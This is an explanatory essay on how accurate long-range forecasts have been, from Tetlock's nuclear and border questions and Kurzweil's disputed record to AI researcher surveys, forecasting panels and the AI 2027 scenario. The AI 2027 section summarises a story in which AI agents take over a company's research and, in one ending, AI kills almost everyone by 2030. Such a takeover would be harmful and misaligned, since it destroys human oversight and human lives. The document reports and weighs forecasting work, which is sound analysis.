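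Two later studies aimed for a broader scope. Fye and colleagues (2013) scored a large collection of technology forecasts and found that those using quantitative methods or covering shorter horizons tended to be more accurate. Muehlhauser thought their methods were unusually transparent and commissioned the same researchers to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts. Mullins finished it in 2018, having registered the plan in advance to avoid choosing the analysis after seeing the results. The examples about carbon dioxide and high-IQ machines come from Mullins's spreadsheet.

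Both studies used a null model, an estimate of how often random guesses would be right, and Muehlhauser found neither model convincing. Such models are difficult to build. A random guess about whether a country's borders will stay the same, expand or contract is right one time in three. But nobody can list all the alternatives to "high-IQ machines by 2000", so the success rate of a random guess has to be guessed.

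### Forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by writing questions with a fixed set of answers. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), 284 experts gave probabilities for elections, economic growth, defence spending and similar matters. The experts struggled to outdo well-informed people from other fields, or a rule that simply extended past rates of change. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the study did not find experts to be no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although many readers concluded that it did.

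The book also didn't test long-range forecasting. Its questions covered periods of up to 25 years, but according to Muehlhauser, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005, so "long-term" in its results mostly meant three to five years. Ten years later, in *Superforecasting*, Tetlock still wrote that there was no evidence anybody could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the very obvious and occasional lucky hits.

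By 2022 the 25-year forecasts on two subjects could be checked. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including those caused by secession. The groups were small, with 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and specialists in the subject were a minority in each.

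Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two baselines. The first predicts no change in any country. The second gives every country the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happened. The second is hard to beat because no forecaster could have known that share beforehand. The table gives average Brier scores, with lower ones better.

| Subject and horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
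|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists did clearly better than everyone else at 10 and 25 years. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to cases in which a country did declare itself a nuclear power, and 9% to cases in which it didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. For predictions about borders, being a specialist made no difference, and scores got worse about two and a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened.

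This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast world politics 25 years ahead, but it is limited. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and their scale had no option between 0 and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. They admit that the result may partly reflect easy questions in a quiet period of history.

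They also checked whether the forecasts for different periods were consistent. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance in ten years and a 67% chance in 25. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance in one period and n is the number of periods. Most people raised their estimates too little as the period got longer, as if stuck near their first answer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula.

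The forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists put it at 11% by 2022, 29% by 2047 and 40% by 2097, while the other forecasters put it at 18%, 30% and 42%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if somebody had, and one run of history cannot show whether they understood the danger or were lucky. The forecasts for 2047 and 2097 cannot be scored yet.

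Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the Brier scores to extrapolate to longer horizons. After a little over 50 years, forecasters on borders would do no better than saying 50% to everything, while the nuclear specialists would still beat that after 100 years. The formula they used can't be right for a sensible forecaster over many centuries. Its score eventually approaches 1, which means complete confidence in the wrong answer every time, but a forecaster can always say 50% and get 0.25.

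### Kurzweil at 7% and at 86%

None of these studies covers Kurzweil or Kaku, on whom the video makers rely, and the records of both are a matter of dispute.

Kurzweil has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, broke this figure down as 115 correct predictions out of 147 since the 1990s, plus another 12 that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Dan Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022) graded the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited, and judged 4 out of 59 correct, or 7%. Counting three doubtful cases as correct would make it 7 out of 62.

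Luu, a software engineer, took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people already famous for being wrong. Most of the futurists made predictions too vague or too distant to grade. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, scored highest of those Luu could grade, at 10%. Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), where Luu stopped reading. In that book, Kaku calls Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous" and bases his own on interviews with more than 150 scientists.

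The 7% and the 86% differ partly because the graders used different sets of predictions. Diamandis counted 147 and Luu scored 59. The Wikipedia list also omits some of Kurzweil's best and worst predictions. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the top human chess player by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, so that the average person's remaining years would never run out. He started from the claim that it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but according to Luu, the real figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

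The rest of the difference comes from the grading. Luu graded each prediction as written and counted near misses as wrong. For example, Kurzweil predicted that telephones would translate between languages, and that machines would turn speech into text for deaf people, in the early 2000s. Luu marked both predictions wrong and wrote in 2022 that phone translation still worked poorly. By 2026 both had become ordinary phone features. A grader could therefore count the predictions as right but early, or as wrong because the date was part of the prediction.

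A timeline from 2005 shows how far apart two graders could be. British Telecom's futurologists predicted AI entities in parliament by 2015 and an AI winning a Nobel Prize in the 2020s, as the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) recalls in *What we got wrong*. The first prediction failed as written, but Albania's government named an AI system as a minister in 2025, which a lenient grader might call a hit ten years late. As for the second, half of the 2024 chemistry prize went to two people for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. (EUISS made a bold prediction of its own, that translation "will always require input from a human translator". AI has since overtaken it.)

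Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised two more scorings of predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999, mostly with volunteers from the online forum LessWrong. Assessors rated each prediction "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". The 2013 scoring covered predictions about 2009 and found about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false. The 2020 scoring covered predictions about 2019 and found 52% false, with almost three times as many false or weakly false as true or weakly true.

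These percentages are shares of votes, not of predictions. If ten people rate ten predictions, and each prediction gets one vote for "true" and nine for "false", then 10% of the votes are for "true" even though the group judged no prediction true. In the 2020 scoring, 12% of the votes were for "true", but when Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out as "true".

Luu's method, by contrast, is harsh. On a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), a prediction counts as "true" only if its average rating is below 1.5. If seven raters say "true" and an eighth says "false", the average is exactly 1.5 and the prediction does not count as true. Luu acknowledges that other ways of combining the votes are defensible. Kurzweil still did badly by every count except the one that Diamandis repeated and Armstrong's first, which was not bad for predictions made ten years ahead.

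The percentage of predictions that come true is a poor measure of skill. If Kurzweil had given each of Luu's 59 predictions a 7% chance, his calibration would have been excellent, with a Brier score of about 0.06. At 90% each, his score would have been about 0.76. Kurzweil's defenders can reasonably argue that bold predictions should fail more often than safe ones. Luu replies that the few successes were mostly safe predictions, such as that there would be no great economic collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019.

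The same problem affects the people Luu presents as better predictors. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his bets, largely by betting against people who expected something drastic. The programmer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions, mostly five to ten years ahead. Luu chose both from memory and admits this could bias the comparison.

### Three science fiction writers

Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, had often heard the objection that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test it, he asked the research firm Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and are famous for their stories rather than for predicting well.

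Arb excluded the three men's fiction and collected 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction. Its researchers searched the files for predictions and paid contractors to grade them. The researchers usually gave an undated prediction the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. The table uses the figures for horizons of 30 years or more from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The last two columns give the share of predictions that came true, first excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, as Karnofsky does, and then counting both as failures.

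| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, unclear cases left out | Share right, unclear cases as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition, and that telephone screens would show documents and passages from books. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein got only one of 17 difficult predictions right, and several of his successes overall were predictions like "there will be no time travel".

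Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and judged the overall record "fine", though he accepts that there is no clear benchmark. He also separates overconfidence from inaccuracy, two complaints that people often conflate. Past forecasters, including Kahn and Wiener, were overconfident, but 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions still came true. He argues that if offhand guesses by novelists do that well, careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously.

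Luu first objects that some of the entries Arb marked right are hardly predictions. One is a string of questions by Asimov about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable. Another is that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" be put to full use, which nothing could prove false. A third is that the effects of pollution will become more apparent with time. Luu would have excluded these and counted near misses as failures, but concedes that the three writers would still be well ahead of Kurzweil and the other futurists.

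The second objection is that Karnofsky compares vague predictions with precise ones. Arb warns in its report that the predictions are usually very vague and rarely name a year and a measurable result. Vague predictions come true more easily, so a 45% success rate on them gives little reason to trust the precise forecasts that Karnofsky and his colleagues make about AI.

Luu's third objection is to Karnofsky's claim that modern forecasters are more careful because they train their calibration and state probabilities. Luu argues that a probability helps only if it comes from a detailed understanding of the subject. Luu applies this objection to a report on AI that Karnofsky relies on, which depends heavily on an assumption about how cheap computing will become.

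Luu's argument about the grading is stronger, because several of the disputed entries could never have turned out false. But regrading the predictions can't settle whether the record is "fine", because neither side has a baseline. Nobody in 1964 asked a group of ordinary educated people to make predictions on the same subjects as Asimov.

### How far ahead the evidence goes

In the studies described here, the longest horizon for scored forecasts with probabilities is 25 years. Kahn and Wiener's list covered 33 years but did not give a probability for each item. Many of the predictions in Arb's collection were for 50 or more years ahead, but most had no date of their own and none had a probability.

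The year 3000 is 974 years away, about 39 times the range of the forecasts on nuclear weapons and borders. If someone scores the forecasts of nuclear war in 2097, the record will extend to a century. Mercier's 1771 novel is set in 2440, which is still 414 years away.

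## How researchers forecast AI and how far ahead they go

AI researchers mostly ask when machines will match human workers, and nearly all their answers fall within the next hundred years. They make these forecasts by surveying one another, entering forecasting tournaments, trading on prediction sites, building models and, in one famous case, writing a story.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have run the best-known surveys since 2016. They write to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted in the first round replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports 2,778 replies in the 2023 round.

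The surveys include two questions about the same achievement. The first is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is about the full automation of labour, which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, regardless of adoption. The table gives the dates by which each has a 50% chance of being feasible, according to the combined answers.

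| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date forecast for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks. In 2023, however, asking researchers about occupations instead of tasks produced a date 69 years later. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations first had to think of a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Picturing a midwife or a judge, for example, may have led them to give later dates.

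The definition seems to affect forecasts less than it should. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked when machines would beat the median worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks, a less demanding standard than "every task". The median answer was 2060, almost the same as for "every task" in 2016 and 2022. Respondents may have overlooked the exact wording and answered a vaguer question, such as "when will AI be as good as us?"

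The dates also move quickly. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for every task came forward by 13 years and the one for every occupation by 48. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious explanation, though researchers had discovered nothing new about the 2040s or the 22nd century in that time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their own field.

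Over 1,000 researchers answered a later round of the survey in December 2024. The median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

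Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also work for firms whose value depends on rapid progress, which may bias their views.

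### A tournament about 2100

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped found, tried to give forecasters a reason to be careful, even about events none would live to see. In 2022 it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Many of the questions covered the period up to 2100.

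Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what other skilled forecasters would say, and earned more the closer they came. If you believe the others are careful and well informed, your best guess at their answer is close to your best guess at the truth. The method gives people an incentive to think hard, but it measures knowledge of other forecasters' opinions. If those forecasters share a mistake, participants who make it too get the best scores.

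*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a central date of 2060 for advanced AI, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts gave a central date of 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The groups' central dates were still 14 years apart after months of exchanging arguments.

By 2025 some of the shorter-term questions could be scored, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the results as *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally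 accurate, and people's accuracy on the shorter-term questions was barely related to how dangerous they thought the coming century would be. The results therefore could not show which group to believe about 2100.

### A panel that answers every month

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first report, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and the general public. The panel had 339 experts when it launched in November 2025. The answers to many of its questions will be known within a few years, so the institute will learn which members are accurate.

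*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the newest figures on AGI, from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey counts a commercial system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

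The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century, or 40%. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. Since nobody expects an undisputed test for AGI, the panel will vote on whether it has arrived, so members are partly forecasting what their colleagues will be willing to call AGI.

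Experts in the same survey estimated how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

The experts disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of the panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at around 81% or higher, while another quarter put it at around 30% or lower. OpenAI published its solution in 2026.

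### AI Digest's timeline

On Metaculus, a forecasting site, anyone can give a probability and build up a track record. Its median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). If the 2022 forecasters had been using all the evidence well, later evidence should have been as likely to push the date back as to bring it forward, and a 22-year shift should have been rare.

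AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists forecasts from Metaculus and from Manifold, a market where people bet play money, in order of date. It resembles the timelines that lead to the year 3000, with a column of headlines about robots, rights for machines and the end of ordinary jobs, but each headline stands for a question that somebody will eventually settle and has a number attached. The site describes its dates as medians, although by the update of 26 June 2026 most entries gave a percentage for a particular month instead. For example, it gave a 50% chance that Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement would be AI-generated and, for a date a few years later, an 83% chance of a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

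The timeline had 123 entries in June. Twelve were due by the end of 2026 and only about fifteen came after 2040, so its entries become sparse much as Future Timeline's do, but a thousand years sooner. The axis ends in 2056. Of the fifteen or so late entries, roughly ten concern when AGI arrives, who builds it or how. Only one, which gives a 16% chance of a rapid jump from AGI to superintelligence by 2050, is clearly about what AGI leads to.

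Different groups of people answer different questions, and nobody reconciles their answers. The forecast chance of AGI arriving before 2028 was 32%, rising to 55% before 2030, 72% before 2035 and 84% before 2046. But it was also 80% before 2039 and 78% before 2040, which is inconsistent because anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. The headlines can also be misleading. According to one, brain-computer interfaces had a 79% chance of becoming "mainstream technology" by December 2026, though the underlying question is presumably much narrower.

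Unlike a storyteller, AI Digest doesn't have to choose what happens, so its list isn't a history of the future, though it can be read as one. If ten unrelated events each have a 50% chance of happening by their dates, the chance that all ten happen on time is about one in a thousand.

AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. In a contest in the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best forecasting programs by only 0.26 points a question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that this difference could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, and that researchers need to find out how quickly the skill fades on other kinds. The programs earned their record on questions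 that resolve quickly, and language models have no such record for forecasts of the year 3000.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer of Kurzgesagt's video, published a scenario in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". He had intended to continue "all the way to AGI and beyond" but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario held up well enough that a reader who missed the publication date might take it for a somewhat garbled history of the four years that followed.

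The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), continues to AGI and beyond. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over more and more of its research. During 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story then has two endings. In one, people slow AI development in time. In the other, they keep racing and AI kills almost everybody in 2030. By 2035 in that ending, machines are building rings of satellites around the Sun. In Future Timeline, ships begin a similar project in 3100.

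It is a scenario by the definition used here, and much of it reads like fiction. But it also contains dozens of predictions specific enough to score, on benchmarks, revenue, company valuations and computing power, and separate papers explain the models behind the dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran wargames, asked experts for comments and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

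The year in the title is the mode of their forecasts, the single most likely year. Their median, the date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, was later. The two differ because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but, as of April 2025, could hardly arrive more than two years before it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another co-author, held over several years. Some early ones are reconstructed from remarks made at the time.

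| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The forecasts of these two were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by the time they wrote the scenario together. Both changed their forecasts mainly because AI did better than they had expected, but Lifland also mentions spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

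The main technical criticism is of how one of the project's models extended METR's task time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete half the time. The model put a lot of weight on the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before, and critics thought the evidence for this was thin. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than its predecessor, infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total. This holds whether today's models can do tasks of one hour or one second, so the date of superhuman coding depends very little on how good AI is now. The economy became infinite in Roodman's model for the same mathematical reason.

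They also found that a curve in a published graph did not come from the model, which affects how the forecast is scored. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that time horizons grew in 2025 at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published curve. Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

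The project later built a new model, and by August 2026 it looked mainly at uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, instead of time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. They assume that uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time and that the doubling took five months. He also estimated that at an uplift of 20, a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

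Anyone can see where this version's date comes from and argue with it, but the starting figure is a weak point because it relies heavily on what engineers believe about their own speed. Kokotajlo gives 1.04 as a rough lower bound, based on an experiment by METR. Starting from 1.04 would require almost nine doublings and push the date to the spring of 2030.

### How the scenario has held up

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Later data raised the estimate to 75%, a pace at which something that takes six months in the scenario takes eight in reality. The August update gives 70 to 90%, depending on the measures included.

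The scenario's forecasts missed in both directions. It predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than forecast, while its revenue was slightly higher than forecast. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, according to Todd, far above the $38 billion the scenario gave for the leading company. The scenario was largely right that AI agents in 2025 would be impressive but unreliable, and that the best would be expensive. China has not merged its AI companies into a national project, which the scenario placed in mid-2026.

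On 10 November 2026 the project made its biggest revision so far. METR had just estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI caused a 1.7-fold speed-up, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think an AI better than any team of human AI researchers will probably exist in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028.

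Lifland and colleagues had updated their model less than three months before, and even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4%. They suspect that the model was wrong, rather than that something unlikely happened. Their new dates come partly from simpler extrapolations and partly from the same model with its less successful runs filtered out. All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although they think people urgently should.

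METR measured how quickly Anthropic improves its models. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) broadly accepted METR's findings but came to doubt the conclusions others drew from them. Many people who expect superintelligence to take decades accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that this would be enough to bring superintelligence sooner, because AI would still need data from the rest of the world. METR's report contains no evidence on that point.

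Tadepalli's other main objection is that AI may account for less of the speed-up than it appears to. Companies whose researchers become more productive will give them more computers for experiments, and the extra computers also speed up the work. Estimates of how much AI helps also rest partly on informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold. Tadepalli calculates that even if the speed-up were sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using AI, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

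The second objection looks strong against the self-reports, though METR treated them only as loose evidence. The forecast of superintelligence depends on whether the first objection is right, and a few more months of data from inside AI companies won't settle that. By January 1, 2028, it will be clear which side was wrong about 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. Because 2040 is a date they recommend, it should not be listed as a prediction beside 2027, the year in their scenario of an outcome they fear.

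### Too slow, and sometimes too fast

Most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own forecasts, made for LEAP in August 2025, were higher than most. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

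Other LEAP forecasts were outdated even sooner. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted that AI would score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast of experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. In spring 2026, the panel's experts predicted that the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

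One cause, in Todd's view, was that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether it would stay fast, so forecasters predicted a pace between the old trend and the new one. Another was that people misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but people tend to expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12%.

Cautious forecasts are sometimes more accurate than bold ones. The 421 people who answered a survey for AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, also made predictions for 2025 that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment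 and economic growth by now were right.

Famous people's predictions have often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that when AI company leaders say six months, people should expect six to eighteen.

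The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions a year for the following twelve months and grades them itself. Even over that short period, only 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 came fully true, while 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

Forecasters often disagree about dates because they disagree about what the evidence means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it points out that two people can agree on every score and still differ by decades over AGI, if one of them thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do real work. That person will not expect AGI sooner just because scores are rising rapidly, and may be right not to.

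Foreign-policy experts disagree about AI's future too. When the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 of them in 2026 about AI and world order in 2035, they disagreed on almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up. Expert answers are so far apart that many must be badly wrong, and the experts' records are still too short to show which. The date an article gives as "what experts predict" depends on the group, definition and wording the writer chose, and a different choice could have moved it by half a century.

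### Where the forecasts stop

The table shows the furthest dates in each kind of work.

| Source | How far it goes |
|---|---|
| State of AI Report | One year ahead |
| *AI 2027* | 2035, in one ending |
| AI Digest's timeline | 2056 |
| LEAP | 2100 |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2100, with a range for advanced AI that runs to 2120 |
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2164, the 2022 date for every occupation |

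Models built on more general evidence can also give late dates. A review by Epoch AI lists a median of 2052 for Cotra's model, which estimates the computing needed by comparison with the human brain. It lists a median after 2100 for another model, which ignores the details of AI and starts from how long ambitious research goals usually take. Neither model covers the years after its own date.

Even questions about subjects that are hard to measure stop at the end of the century. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports a survey of 582 AI researchers on when AI will have subjective experience. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100, the latest date the survey asked about.

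One reason is that forecasters want to be scored on their accuracy. LEAP's questions about 2026 are useful because the results will show whose forecasts for 2030 to trust, but there is no such benefit for dates when everyone involved will be dead. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem only by scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's forecasts instead of what happens.

The measurements also stop applying at AGI, once machines do all the work. Researchers define AGI by comparison with human workers, measure time horizons in human hours, and measure uplift as a speed-up of human engineers. The project's forecasters date what comes next relative to fully automated coding. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after that milestone, and Lifland about two years after. Beyond superintelligence, they describe two possible endings, in one of which nobody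 is alive in 2035.

A forecaster would have to settle that before saying anything useful about 2300, let alone 3000. The researchers disagree about it at least as much as about the date of AGI. Their disagreement over dates is small on a scale of a thousand years. If AGI arrives in 2027, that leaves 973 years until 3000, and if machines can't do every occupation until 2116, that leaves 884. None of the surveys, panels or markets includes a question about those centuries.

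## How news outlets and audiences respond

On 3 November 2022 the *Daily Mail* published pictures of Mindy, an imagined woman from the year 3000 created by TollFreeForwarding, a company that sells virtual phone numbers. She had a hunched back, a thick neck, an elbow fixed at a right angle, a hand curled as if around a phone, and a second set of eyelids. The *Mail* blamed these features on our reliance on technology.

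Mindy is not an AI timeline, although some reporters thought an AI had made her. Her case is useful because so much of the record is still online, from the company's original post to copies made three years later. There is much less evidence about how the press and the public respond to actual AI timelines.

### A future human from a phone company

TollFreeForwarding wrote the original post for employers. Early on, the company mentions how a virtual phone number helps a business expand abroad, and it ends with advice on rest breaks, kitchen snacks and gym memberships. In between, it asks whether Mindy could be "the human of 3000 and beyond", then concedes that people are "far from likely" to end up looking like her, because her features are exaggerated.

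Most of the quoted experts were talking about living people. A doctor from a New York spine hospital explained that looking down at a phone tires the neck muscles, and another doctor said that keeping an elbow bent can stretch a nerve and numb the fingers. Neither mentioned evolution, and parents don't pass on a strained neck to their children. The New Daily's *Not so smart phone* (2022) pointed out that natural selection would produce Mindy only if the environment became so hostile to people with healthy posture that only those with an inherited stoop were left to breed.

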